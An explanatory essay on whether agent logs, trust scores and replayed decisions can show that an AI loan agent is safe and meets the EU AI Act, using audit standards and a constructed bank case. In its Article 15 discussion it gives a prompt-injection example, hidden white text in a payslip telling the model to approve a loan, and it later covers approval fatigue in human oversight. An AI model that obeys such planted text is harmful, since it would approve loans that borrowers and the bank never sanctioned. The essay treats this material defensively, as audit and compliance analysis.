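# Logs, scores and reproducible decisions as evidence that AI agents operate safely

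## AI agents, their records and what an auditor has to conclude

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions through software tools. An agent can order a customer's credit report, approve the loan and send the letter, whereas a chatbot can tell the customer how loans work. Because agents change things in the world, the companies that run them have to convince boards, customers and regulators that the agents operate safely. As evidence, they can offer logs of what the agent did, a numerical score that changes as the agent behaves better or worse, and a demonstration that re-running past decisions gives the same results.

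What this evidence proves is partly a legal question. The European Union's AI Act sets rules on accuracy, robustness (how well performance holds up under errors, faults and changed conditions) and record-keeping for uses it classes as high-risk, such as judging whether a person is creditworthy. The Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the term "AI agent" has no legal definition, but that the Act's definitions of an AI system and of a general-purpose model cover agents. The high-risk rules will start to apply on 2 December 2027 to uses such as lending.

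### From a proposed action to a log entry

A language model by itself only produces text, so something else has to turn the text into action. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards agency, describes an agent system as a generative model plus "scaffolding software that equips the model with tools". Engineers widely call this software the harness, after the tack that lets a horse pull a cart. Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, gives it four necessary parts:

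- a loop in which the model reasons, acts and observes the result
- an interface to tools
- some management of what text the model sees at each step
- at least one control, such as a limit or a check in ordinary code, that does not depend on the model's obedience

The harness that matters to an auditor is the program that runs the agent, carries out its tool calls and usually writes its log. People also use the word "harness" for whole products and for testing software. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out a design in which the model does the reasoning and the harness does everything else, including logging every step.

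In an invented example, a bank's agent is working on an application for a personal loan of 18,000 euros. The harness sends the model the application, the bank's instructions, a list of available tools and the results of earlier steps. The model returns a proposal to call the tool that approves loans, with the application number, amount, interest rate and term filled in. The proposal is only text, so the loan has not been approved yet.

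The harness passes the proposal to a policy engine, which is ordinary rule-based software that allows or blocks each action the agent proposes. A machine must be able to check its rules. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) calls these structural policies and gives the example of a rule that a certain tool requires the user's prior approval. Suppose the bank forbids approving any loan without a verified income figure on file, and this file has none. The policy engine blocks the call. The harness reports the refusal to the model, which then proposes to fetch the applicant's payslip data. The policy engine allows that, the figure comes back, and the model proposes the approval again. This time the policy engine allows the call, and the harness sends it to the bank's loan system, which books the loan and returns a confirmation. Checks like these need not slow an agent down much.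 Nian and colleagues measured a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds for checking actions before they ran and keeping a tamper-evident record of them.

The harness then writes an entry in the log, the time-ordered record of what the agent did. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives two sample entries for an agent that sends emails. Both contain an identifier that links the entry to records in other systems, the agent's name and version, the user it acted for, the tool it called, the call's arguments (the recipient and a digital fingerprint of the attachment) and the time. One also names the permission the agent relied on, while the other has only a confirmation the user gave in the agent's own interface. A loan agent's entry would look similar, with the application number, amount and interest rate as arguments and the policy engine's result beside them.

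Nian and colleagues want an agent's log to cover the actions that matter to some policy, including tool calls, external requests, file operations, database queries, approvals and tasks handed to other agents. The log does not need to record everything that happens inside the model. An auditor should be able to work out from it what happened, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible, and whether the evidence can be trusted.

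A trust score is a number, updated during operation, that is meant to sum up how safely an agent is behaving. In one simple version, the score starts at 100, drops a few points whenever the policy engine blocks a proposal or a tool call fails, and rises again after a run of clean actions. In the example above, the blocked approval might lower the score from 94 to 91, and the harness would log the change. Companies normally set a minimum score, and the harness pauses the agent and alerts a person if the score falls below it.

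### What an assurance engagement is

Auditors already have a method, called an assurance engagement, for checking what an organisation says about itself. The most general rules for it are in *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), a standard from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) that covers subjects other than past financial results, such as greenhouse gas emissions or compliance with a law. An engagement has at least three parties. The responsible party answers for the subject being examined, the practitioner (the auditor) gathers evidence and reaches a conclusion, and the intended users rely on that conclusion. In the most familiar form, the organisation makes a statement about itself and the auditor reports on whether that statement is materially wrong.

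An auditor can offer two levels of assurance. Reasonable assurance is the higher level, and the auditor gives it as a positive opinion. Limited assurance takes less work and carries more risk of error, so the auditor reports only whether they found anything to suggest the claim is wrong. Both levels require a claim, suitable criteria to measure it against, and enough good evidence.

Many statements about agents can't be audited as worded. Zhao adapts the ISAE 3000 method to agents and calls a claim auditable when someone has specified the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict, all before reading any record. "Our agent is safe" fails this test, and so does "a person approves every external email". In Zhao's worked example, the company rewrites the second statement to say that whenever the agent emailed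 an attachment to an outside address during March, it complied with version 3 of a named policy. The new claim can be checked, but it is narrower than the original because it leaves out emails without attachments and allows one approval to cover a batch.

An auditor can reach one of three verdicts on a claim about every action in some set. A single authenticated violation contradicts the claim. To support it, the auditor needs evidence that the records captured every action in scope and that each action complied. In all other cases, Zhao calls the claim undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

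Criteria are the benchmarks that the auditor measures against. The IAASB lists five properties that make them suitable:

- *Relevance*: the result helps the intended users decide something.
- *Completeness*: the criteria leave out nothing that could reasonably be expected to change those decisions.
- *Reliability*: different auditors who apply them in similar circumstances get reasonably consistent results.
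- *Neutrality*: the result is free from bias.
- *Understandability*: the intended users can follow the result.

Vague descriptions of expectations are not suitable criteria. Two auditors could disagree about every file if the criterion were "the agent treats applicants responsibly". They could apply "every approved loan had a verified income figure less than 90 days old" consistently, but that criterion is too narrow to show on its own that the lending was sound. Auditors presume that criteria set by law are suitable unless something indicates otherwise. An organisation may also design its own criteria, but they are unsuitable if the resulting report would mislead the people who rely on it.

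Audit evidence has to be sufficient and appropriate. Sufficiency is the quantity of evidence, and an auditor needs more when the risk of a wrong statement is higher and less when the evidence is better. Appropriateness is the quality of the evidence, meaning its relevance to the claim and its reliability. The IAASB warns that gathering more evidence may not make up for poor quality. For example, a million log entries about response times would not support a claim about lending decisions, because they are not relevant to it.

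The standard also gives rules of thumb for judging reliability. Evidence from outside the organisation is generally more reliable than evidence from inside it, and inside evidence is more reliable when the controls over it work. Auditors' own observations are more reliable than their inferences, and documents are more reliable than spoken accounts. There are exceptions, such as when an outside source is ignorant or biased. When a loan agent orders credit reports, for example, the bank's log lists the requests sent, and the credit bureau keeps its own list of the requests received. The bureau's list is an independent record, meaning a record of the same events kept by a party or component that the agent and its harness do not control. Matching lists give the auditor stronger evidence than either list alone, and the auditor has to find the reason for any differences. Signed assurances from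 management are necessary but never sufficient. Even with all this evidence, the IAASB expects it to be "persuasive rather than conclusive".

These rules predate AI agents, and the related standards for financial audits are being revised. In *Strengthening the Risk-Based Audit Framework*, the IAASB (2026) proposes redefining audit evidence to reflect the digital environment and strengthening the requirements for judging its relevance and reliability. Comments on the proposals close on 15 December 2026.

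### Who the auditor may be

An internal audit team or an outside firm can do this work. The internal team belongs to the company and checks the departments that run the agent. Under ISAE 3000, the practitioner cannot be the responsible party, so the people responsible for the agent cannot also give assurance on it. The standard does allow the responsible party to hire the outside firm.

Under the EU's AI Act, a notified body is an organisation that national authorities have formally designated to assess whether systems comply with EU law. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, notified bodies are involved in assessing some biometric systems and AI in certain regulated products. For the other uses on the Act's high-risk list, including credit decisions, the provider (the party that places the system on the market or puts it into service under its own name) assesses its own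 system through a procedure the Act calls internal control. The Commission has the power to change this and involve notified bodies in those assessments. According to a notice on the page, its text predates amendments made in July 2026 by the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

Public bodies called market surveillance authorities enforce the Act. According to the European Commission's *Article 74* page, the authority for an AI system that a bank uses in its financial services is normally the national financial supervisor. The supervisor gets full access to the provider's documentation and the system's training and testing data, to the extent its tasks require. It can also demand the source code, but only if it needs the code to assess conformity and checks based on the data and documentation have been exhausted or have proved insufficient.

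### The loan agent: a constructed case

The following case is constructed. No such bank exists, and the figures come from no real system.

A bank uses an agent to handle applications for personal loans. It licenses the language model from a developer, but it built the rest of the system, including the harness, and runs it under its own name. That makes the bank both the provider and the deployer, the Act's word for the party that uses a system. In one quarter the agent handles 20,000 applications. For each one it collects documents, orders a credit report, works out what the applicant can afford, and then approves the loan, declines it or passes the file to a loan officer. The agent might approve a loan that the applicant cannot repay, refuse someone on false grounds, or send one customer's data to another.

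A policy engine checks every tool call before the harness carries it out, and the harness logs the call, the policy engine's decision and the result. The agent also has a trust score from 0 to 100. If the score drops below 60, the limit the bank has set, the harness stops the agent until a person has reviewed it. During the quarter the score fell 216 times, or about once for every 93 applications, but never below 60.

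After the quarter ended, an audit firm hired by the bank picked 500 decisions at random, one in every forty, and replayed them. This meant computing each decision again from the recorded inputs and comparing the result with the original. All 500 matched.

The bank now makes this argument:

1. The log holds every relevant action as it happened.
2. Replayed decisions come out the same.
3. The score falls when the danger of harm rises.
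4. The score stayed above its limit.
5. So the agent operated safely.
6. So it meets the law's accuracy and robustness requirements.

Steps 1 to 4 are premises, and steps 5 and 6 are the conclusions that the bank draws from them. Steps 2 and 4 depend on step 1, because the replay inputs and the score history both come from the log. Step 3 connects a number to something outside the bank's computers, the danger of harm to applicants or to the bank. Step 5 is about what happened in 20,000 real cases, while step 6 adds the requirements of a legal text.

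An auditor who reports on this argument has to decide, for each step, which criterion applies and whether the evidence is sufficient and appropriate. The IAASB notes that assurance about a period is generally harder to obtain than assurance about a point in time, and that a conclusion about a process ordinarily covers only the period examined. Even a fully favourable report on the bank's agent would therefore cover only that one quarter.

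## What the EU AI Act requires on accuracy, robustness and record-keeping

The bank ends its argument by claiming that its loan agent meets the law's accuracy and robustness requirements. Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets those requirements, and Article 12 covers record-keeping. Both articles apply only to high-risk systems, so an auditor first has to determine whether the loan agent is one and when the rules start to apply to it.

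### When an agent counts as high-risk

The Act classifies systems by what people use them for. Annex I lists EU laws on products such as medical devices and toys. An AI system is high-risk if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an assessment by an outside body. Annex III lists high-risk uses in areas such as education, employment and law enforcement. One is evaluating the creditworthiness of individual people, except to detect financial fraud. The loan agent evaluates creditworthiness on every file. If the bank used the same model and harness to book meeting rooms, that agent would not be high-risk.

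Article 6 exempts Annex III systems from the high-risk rules if they pose no significant risk, for example because they only perform a narrow procedural task or prepare material for a human assessment. The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, and profiling includes automatically evaluating someone's economic situation. Working out what an applicant can afford is profiling, so the high-risk rules would apply to the bank even if a loan officer signed off on each decision. According to *EU AI Act* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission has released draft guidelines on classification that cover the role of human oversight and how to treat complex or interconnected systems.

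The European Union amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed the high-risk requirements. They now apply to Annex III uses from 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026, and to AI in Annex I products from 2 August 2028. The legislators cited late technical standards and member states' delays in setting up their authorities. They did not change the wording of Articles 12 and 15.

The high-risk rules cover a system already in service before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If the bank launches its loan agent before 2 December 2027 and never changes the design, Article 15 will not apply to it, and step 6 will be a claim about requirements the agent does not have to meet. In practice, few agents stay the same for long, because developers retire old model versions and companies add tools. The example therefore assumes that the bank launched the agent after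 that date, so the requirements apply in full.

### Article 15, clause by clause

Under Article 15(1) of the EU AI Act, providers must design and develop high-risk AI systems so that they achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle.

None of Article 15's five paragraphs sets a minimum accuracy, a maximum error rate or a required number of tests. Under Article 8, compliance takes account of the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. The appropriate level for a loan agent is therefore likely to be higher than for an agent that suggests films, and it may rise as the technology improves. Article 15(2) requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods.

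Article 9, on risk management, still requires providers to test their systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds". Providers choose these themselves, but must define them in advance and make them suit the system's purpose. Some of this testing has to happen before launch. The bank might decide, for instance, that no more than 2% of approvals may go to applicants who cannot afford the loan. An auditor can then check whether the agent met the limit, but without a standard it is much harder to check whether the limit was sensible for consumer lending.

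The Act also does not define "lifecycle" or "consistent" performance, so it is unclear how a provider can ensure consistent performance in practice, as *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) points out. The most natural reading is that accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity must stay at the same level over time, since the phrase "in those respects" refers back to them. On that reading, an agent that judged 97% of files correctly in January and 88% in June would not be performing consistently, even if re-running each decision gave the same result.

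Nolte and colleagues also note that the duty applies to the whole system, while machine-learning research mostly studies models. A developer may publish excellent test results for the model the bank licenses, but those results do not cover the bank's instructions, tools, document reader or applicants, so the bank needs results for the agent as it runs.

The third paragraph requires the provider to declare the levels of accuracy, and the metrics used to measure them, in the instructions for use that it supplies to deployers. Article 13 sets out what else those instructions must contain. The bank is both provider and deployer, so it will be writing instructions for its own staff. The declaration is still useful to an auditor, because it commits the bank to a figure and a way of measuring it. A figure such as "94% accurate" needs a stated metric, because it could mean that the agent agreed with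 experienced loan officers on 94% of files, or that 94% of the people it approved repaid, and an agent could do well on one measure and poorly on the other.

The fourth paragraph requires a system to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, particularly those caused by interaction with people or other systems. For a loan agent, these include a timeout at the credit bureau, a monthly income entered as annual income, and two documents that give different addresses. The provider must take technical and organisational measures against such problems, and the article mentions backup and fail-safe plans as one option.

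Nolte and colleagues observe that Article 15 does not clarify what role accuracy plays in measuring robustness. One method is to measure how far accuracy falls when something goes wrong, but a bank could also reasonably count a safe refusal to decide as a success. If the credit bureau is down and the agent passes the file to a loan officer, the agent has coped well with the fault without making a decision that could be scored for accuracy.

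The same paragraph requires providers of systems that continue to learn after launch to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the inputs for later operations. Suppose the loan agent learns from the repayment records of past borrowers and has been refusing most self-employed applicants. It will see few repayments from self-employed people and may go on refusing them for lack of evidence. The article does not make clear whether the rule also covers an agent whose model stays fixed but which consults notes on earlier cases. A careful provider would test such an agent for feedback loops anyway.

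The fifth paragraph requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, the provider's measures must address corrupted training data, corrupted pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model. Nolte and colleagues classify unintentional problems under robustness and deliberate ones under cybersecurity. For example, the bank has a robustness problem if the agent's document reader mistakes a 3 for an 8 on a blurred payslip, and a cybersecurity problem if an applicant hides a line of white text in the payslip instructing the model to approve the loan. The loan amount might be equally wrong either way, but the bank needs different tests to find each weakness.

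Under the 2026 amendment, systems that fall under the EU's separate law on the cybersecurity of digital products, and satisfy its conditions, count as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. The amendment has no equivalent provision for accuracy or robustness.

### What the logs are for, and how long they last

Article 12 is short. High-risk systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over their lifetime. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, the logging must capture events relevant to three purposes:

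- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification
- helping the provider monitor the system after launch
- helping the deployer monitor the system in operation

The three purposes of logging in Article 12 all concern finding problems, so the logs serve as material for an investigation, not as proof that the system performs well. A loan agent could comply fully with the article while making bad decisions, as long as it recorded the relevant events.

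Article 12 sets minimum log contents for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result. Article 12 gives no such list for a lending agent, so the bank has to decide which events are relevant and should be able to defend its choice. Article 12 also does not require a tamper-evident log or an independent record.

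Besides building systems that can record events, providers must keep the logs under their control. Article 19 requires them to do so for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. Banks keep these logs as part of the documentation that financial services law already requires.

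Six months is short for lending. A borrower with a five-year loan may make every payment for a year and then default. If the bank deleted its logs after six months, it would lose the inputs to most decisions before it could tell which were mistakes. Because the period must suit the system's purpose, a supervisor has grounds to expect longer storage, although data protection law limits how long a bank can hold personal information.

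### Duties before and after launch

Article 9 requires a risk management process that runs throughout the system's life. The provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them, take measures against them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. For the loan agent, the risks would include refusing people because of their ethnic origin and making errors that are rare overall but common in one group, which may not show up in an average accuracy figure.

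Article 11, as amended in 2026, requires the provider to write technical documentation, which must "demonstrate" that the system complies. Annex IV sets the minimum contents, including the metrics for accuracy and robustness, signed and dated test reports, and the system's accuracy for the specific groups of people on whom it is meant to be used. A bank that held only logs, score histories and replay results would have large gaps in this documentation.

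Under Article 43, the provider of a lending system assesses its own conformity, and no outsider has to review the technical documentation before launch. The provider checks that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, examines the technical documentation, and verifies that the design process and the plan for monitoring the system after launch match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity. Because the provider is vouching for its own system, an auditor should treat the declaration as a claim to be tested.

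After a system launches, Article 72 requires the provider to actively collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, from deployers or other sources, to evaluate whether the system still complies. For a loan agent, useful data would include missed payments, complaints, and refusals that a loan officer later overturned. Little of this appears in a log of the agent's own actions. The provider must follow a written monitoring plan, and the Commission must publish guidance and a template for these plans by 2 September 2027, three months before the Annex III date. To give providers more flexibility, the amendment removed the Commission's power to impose a binding template.

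Providers must also report serious incidents to the authorities under Article 73, normally within 15 days of learning of them and sooner in the most serious cases. The definition covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. One bad loan would probably not qualify. The most likely serious incident for a loan agent is unlawful discrimination. Each refusal can look reasonable on its own, so to detect discrimination the bank would have to compare outcomes across groups of similar applicants rather than read individual log entries.

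If the bank's financial supervisor investigates, Article 74 lets it examine the source code when the documentation and data are not enough. The 2026 amendment put many other systems under the Commission's AI Office when one company or group built both the system and its underlying model, but it exempted financial institutions' systems that financial supervisors already oversee. A bank that trained its own model would therefore still answer to its usual supervisor.

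### When a change counts as a substantial modification

An assessment made at launch covers the agent only as it was then. Article 43 of the Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". The *Article 12* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu defines this as a change after launch that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters its intended purpose.

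Some cases are easy to judge. If the bank assessed the agent for personal loans and later lets it approve mortgages, the intended purpose has changed. Moving the log files to a new server, with no other changes, probably doesn't affect compliance.

Replacing the language model is harder to classify. The new version might be better on average but worse at reading handwritten payslips. The bank has to measure accuracy and robustness again to know whether the change affects compliance with Article 15, and so whether it needs a new assessment. Small edits can raise the same problem, since one new sentence in the agent's instructions might change how it treats irregular income.

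For systems that continue to learn, Article 43 exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation. The definition's reference to planned changes suggests that a bank could prepare for model updates similarly, by describing the kind of update it expects and the tests each new version must pass. The bank would also need to log the exact model version behind every decision. Otherwise the developer could update the model under the same name, and the bank might keep relying on an assessment of a system it no longer runs.

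### Where the standards stand

Much of the vagueness in Article 15 is deliberate. The EU usually puts broad requirements in its product laws and leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write at the European Commission's request. Using the standards is voluntary, but once the Commission has cited one in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it gains a presumption of conformity. The Commission says this shifts the burden of proof, because public authorities must then disprove conformity.

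Under Article 40, the presumption extends only to the requirements that the standard covers, and an authority can rebut it with evidence that the system falls short. It also depends on the provider following the standard, which an auditor has to check. Draft standards and finished standards that the Commission has not cited give no presumption.

Only one harmonised standard, EN 18286, has so far been cited in the Official Journal. It covers quality management, meaning an organisation's procedures for developing, checking and maintaining AI systems. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July. The policy database Digital Policy Alert dates the citation to 14 October, and Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) dates the Commission's announcement to 19 October. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing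 updated on 21 October 2026, lists EN 18286 as the only harmonised standard published, with the rest still in development. CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines for the full set in April and August 2025.

EN 18286 helps little with step 6. A company that follows it is presumed to meet the quality management requirements of Article 17, but that presumption doesn't cover the accuracy of any particular agent. The standard helps banks even less. If a bank complies with the internal governance rules in financial services law, Article 17 already treats it as meeting the quality management requirements, except those on risk management, post-market monitoring and incident reporting.

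The standards most relevant to the bank's evidence are unfinished. CEN-CENELEC's draft *prEN 18229-1* (2026) covers logging, and CEN has sent it out for comment at a stage called the Enquiry. It includes separate lists of events for post-market monitoring and for helping deployers monitor a system, so it could specify much of what Article 12 leaves open. Its companion, prEN 18229-2, covers accuracy and robustness. Until the Commission cites it or another standard on the same subject, a provider has to argue from the wording of Article 15 and from its own thresholds.

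ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standards project on logging for AI systems. European standards bodies can adopt an international standard in full, but following it creates a presumption of conformity with the Act only if the Commission cites the European version. International standards also do not always fit the Act. The Commission asked for a new quality management standard because the existing international one, ISO/IEC 42001, had different goals and definitions from the Act.

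The first versions of the European standards may also have known weaknesses. CEN and CENELEC said in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) that they would skip the final vote on a draft if the Enquiry went well, and deal with comments from the Enquiry in the next version. They called this exceptional and temporary. An auditor who relies on an early standard should find out which objections its drafters postponed.

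### Testing the bank's legal conclusion

Even if the bank's log, trust score and replays are all genuine, they cover the legal duties very unevenly.

| Duty | What the bank's evidence contributes | What the bank still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Logging (Article 12) | The log, if it captures the relevant events | Reasons for its choice of events |
| Keeping logs (Articles 19 and 26) | Dated log files | A storage period that suits the length of the loans |
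| Appropriate accuracy (Article 15) | A list of decisions to check | Correct answers to check them against, and a threshold set in advance |
| Consistent performance (Article 15) | Dates, and model versions if the bank logs them | Accuracy measured repeatedly over time |
| Declared accuracy (Article 15) | Nothing directly | A measured level and a named metric |
| Resilience to faults (Article 15) | A record of past faults, and a rule that stops the agent | Tests with deliberate faults |
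| Resistance to attacks (Article 15) | Possible traces of past attempts | Tests with simulated attacks |
| Post-market monitoring (Article 72) | Part of the data | Repayments, complaints and overturned decisions |

Under Article 15, the rule that stops the agent when its trust score falls below 60 could count as a fail-safe plan, and so as one of the bank's robustness measures. To show that the rule works, the bank would have to create a dangerous fault in a test and check whether the score fell far enough, and soon enough, to stop the agent before it approved the wrong loans. The quarter's records don't test the rule, because the score never fell to 60 and so the rule never stopped the agent.

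The replays provide weaker support than the similarity between "consistently" and "reproducibly" suggests, because the audit firm did not compare any decision with the one the agent should have made. If the agent had misread the same type of payslip in 40 of the 500 files, and the recorded inputs contained the misread figures, the replays would have reproduced all 40 errors.

Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* page, a compliance checklist from a German research institute, gives examples of what would count as evidence, including documented accuracy, error rates and limits, and reports of robustness tests under difficult or imperfect conditions. The bank has offered neither the documentation nor the test reports. Under Zhao's scheme of verdicts, the auditor would have to call step 6 undecidable and name the accuracy measurements and robustness tests as the missing records.

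## Correct configuration and safe operation

The legal conclusion in step 6 of the bank's argument rests on step 5, the claim that the agent operated safely. Companies often support that kind of statement with evidence for something narrower. For the loan agent, there are four claims that people easily run together:

1. The agent's setup matches the bank's specification.
2. The controls worked throughout the quarter.
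3. Every action complied with the bank's policy.
4. The actions did no unacceptable harm.

Most people who ask whether the agent was safe want to know about claim 4. Each of the other claims can be true while the next one is false. Claim 1 needs configuration evidence, which covers the system's permissions, rules, versions and approval steps. The other claims also need operational evidence, which covers what the system did in use and what resulted.

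### How a correct setup can still end in a bad loan

To check the setup, an auditor compares the bank's specification with the tools the agent may call, the rules in the policy engine and the model version. Zhao also wants the identifiers in the run records to match, because otherwise the auditor might be examining a configuration the bank never ran. Suppose everything matches, including a setting that requires the harness to hold each tool call until the policy engine responds. One Saturday, a software bug makes the harness proceed without a response, and for six hours the agent approves loans without any check, even though the settings are still correct.

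To find out whether the controls worked, the auditor needs tests from across the quarter and a record of outages. One test is to take past proposals that broke a rule and confirm that the policy engine blocked them. An engine can pass this test and still allow a breach of the bank's policy, because many engines judge each request separately and keep no memory of earlier ones. Suppose the policy says that no customer may owe more than 25,000 euros in personal loans, but the engine only compares each new loan with that limit. A customer who gets two loans of 18,000 euros then owes 36,000 euros, even though the engine applied its rule as written both times. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, warns about this kind of failure, in which individually permitted actions add up to something nobody authorised.

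Checking compliance requires the version of the policy in force and a record of every action. Some policies are hard to check even then. Zhao notes that a record's fields cannot show whether an agent disclosed identifying information, because that depends on what the text means. Even if the loan agent complied on every file, a loan it approved could still do harm. The policy accepts a payslip less than 90 days old as proof of income. In September, a hotel worker applies with a genuine payslip from August, the busiest month of the year. The agent approves the loan, but the season ends in October and the borrower can't make the payments.

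The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, in *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025), alleged that the lender Earnest used a "Knockout Rule" that automatically refused applicants because of their immigration status. It also alleged that Earnest's model used the average default rate at an applicant's school, which penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. Earnest settled the allegations and agreed to stop both practices. The case concerned scoring models and fixed rules, not an agent, but if the allegations are true, the Knockout Rule caused harm while working as intended.

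To judge harm, an auditor needs the outcome data that the bank's post-market monitoring should already provide, comparisons between groups of applicants, and a definition of unacceptable harm that the bank set in advance. But a good outcome doesn't prove that the controls worked. If everyone who got an unchecked loan that Saturday repays it, the bank was lucky. Financial auditors already make this distinction under *AS 2201*, the standard on controls over financial reporting from the US audit regulator, the PCAOB. The severity of a weakness depends on whether there is a reasonable possibility of an error getting through, even if none has.

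### Design and operating effectiveness

The same standard distinguishes between a control's design effectiveness and its operating effectiveness. A control's design is effective if the control would achieve its purpose when competent people with the right authority operate it as prescribed. Its operation is effective if it ran as designed and the person performing it had that authority and competence. The bank's 25,000-euro rule has a design problem because it ignores existing loans, while the Saturday bug is an operating problem.

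The PCAOB ranks tests by how much evidence they ordinarily produce. In increasing order, they are asking staff, watching them work, inspecting documents, and performing the control again. Asking staff is never enough by itself. For the loan agent, performing the control again could mean running recorded proposals through a separate copy of the rules and comparing the results. Testing over a longer period produces more evidence. An auditor generally needs less evidence to conclude that a control failed than that it worked.

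A control can also be considered effective despite an occasional deviation, because no control gives absolute assurance. This is another reason to distinguish claim 2 from claim 3. A single unauthorised loan would contradict the claim that every action complied with policy, but an auditor might still conclude that the control was effective overall.

Many companies know this distinction from SOC 2 reports, in which an independent accountant examines a service provider's controls over matters such as security and confidentiality. Journal of Accountancy's *Expanding Service Organization Controls Reporting* (2011) describes two types. In a Type 1 report, the accountant gives an opinion on whether the provider describes its system fairly and whether its controls are suitably designed, meaning that they "are able to meet" the criteria if they operate effectively. A Type 2 report adds an opinion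 on whether the controls operated effectively over a stated period, along with the accountant's tests and results. According to the article, there is no generally accepted minimum period, so a reader should check how long the tests ran.

A Type 2 report is much better evidence than a Type 1 report, but it may not cover harm. According to *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), the accountant assesses whether the controls gave reasonable assurance that the company met its own service commitments and system requirements. If a supplier of loan agents promised to keep data confidential and the service running, it could receive a clean Type 2 report on those promises while its agent approved loans that borrowers couldn't afford.

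### Evidence before, during and after a run

The questions an auditor can ask depend on when the audit takes place. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for methods of auditing agents, divides the evidence into three states. Before a run, the auditor has only the declared configuration and can ask whether the agent has more permissions than it needs. During the run, the auditor has a growing record, which may give early warning of a failure. Afterwards, the auditor has the finished record and can ask whether the run failed, at which step and why.

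An agent's configuration can show what it was able to do, but finding out what it did requires a run record. Run records can be hard to interpret. Given 126 failed runs, GPT-5.5 identified the decisive mistake 45% of the time, and the newer GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 did so between 45% and 50% of the time.

CatchBench's configuration test covers 1,187 configurations from six sources. The task is to flag permissions that an agent doesn't need. Five simple rules that draw on guidance from the software security organisation OWASP achieved an F1 score of 0.654, compared with 0.601 for flagging every permission.

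F1 combines two measures. Precision is the share of flagged permissions that really are unnecessary, and recall is the share of unnecessary permissions that the method flags. The formula is:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The score runs from 0 to 1, and both false alarms and misses lower it. Flagging every permission gives perfect recall, so the score then depends only on the share of permissions that are unnecessary. A score of 0.601 implies that this share was about 43%. The rules missed 9% of the unnecessary permissions (a recall of 0.910), and about half of their alarms were false (an implied precision of about 0.51).

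The results by source look very different from the pooled score:

| Source | How the benchmark decided what was unnecessary | F1, flagging everything | F1, five rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| crewai | Language models judged it | 0.388 | 0.448 |
| n8n | Language models judged it | 0.154 | 0.411 |
| mcp | Language models judged it | 0.654 | 0.644 |
| injecagent | Relabelled lists of user and attacker tools | 0.750 | 0.961 |
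| sweagent | The agent didn't use it in a recorded run | 0.574 | 0.570 |
| synthetic | Researchers added it deliberately | 0.763 | 0.842 |
| All sources | Mixed | 0.601 | 0.654 |

On two of the six sources, the rules did slightly worse than flagging everything. One of these, mcp, contains large servers that dominate the pooled figure. The best result, 0.961 on injecagent, is also suspect. Every configuration there begins with the tool the user needs, so a method that flags everything after the first item finds all 510 unnecessary permissions without a mistake and without reading any tool names.

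The labels also measure different things. On sweagent, "unnecessary" means the agent didn't use a permission in one run. A loan agent might not use its tool for reporting suspected fraud in one run, but need it for the next application. If the bank said these five rules had found nothing wrong with its agent, an auditor should ask how the rules performed on similar agents, compared with flagging everything. None of the six sources can show how well the rules would work on the bank's own system.

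### An approval step, a click and a judgement

Suppose the bank now requires a loan officer to approve every loan above 15,000 euros. The configuration can show that the approval step exists, and the log can show that someone clicked "approve" under the officer's account at 14:32. Neither shows that the officer considered whether the applicant could afford the loan.

Even the click may prove less than it seems to. In Zhao's email example, the company's authorisation server had no permission matching the logged confirmation. A matching permission would show that the officer approved this amount for this applicant, but not what the officer understood.

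People who approve many requests may stop reading them, a problem called approval fatigue. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Perplexity and Anthropic have identified it as a core vulnerability. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, an announcement about the company's coding agent, reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone is weak evidence of carelessness, since most of the prompts were probably for safe commands.

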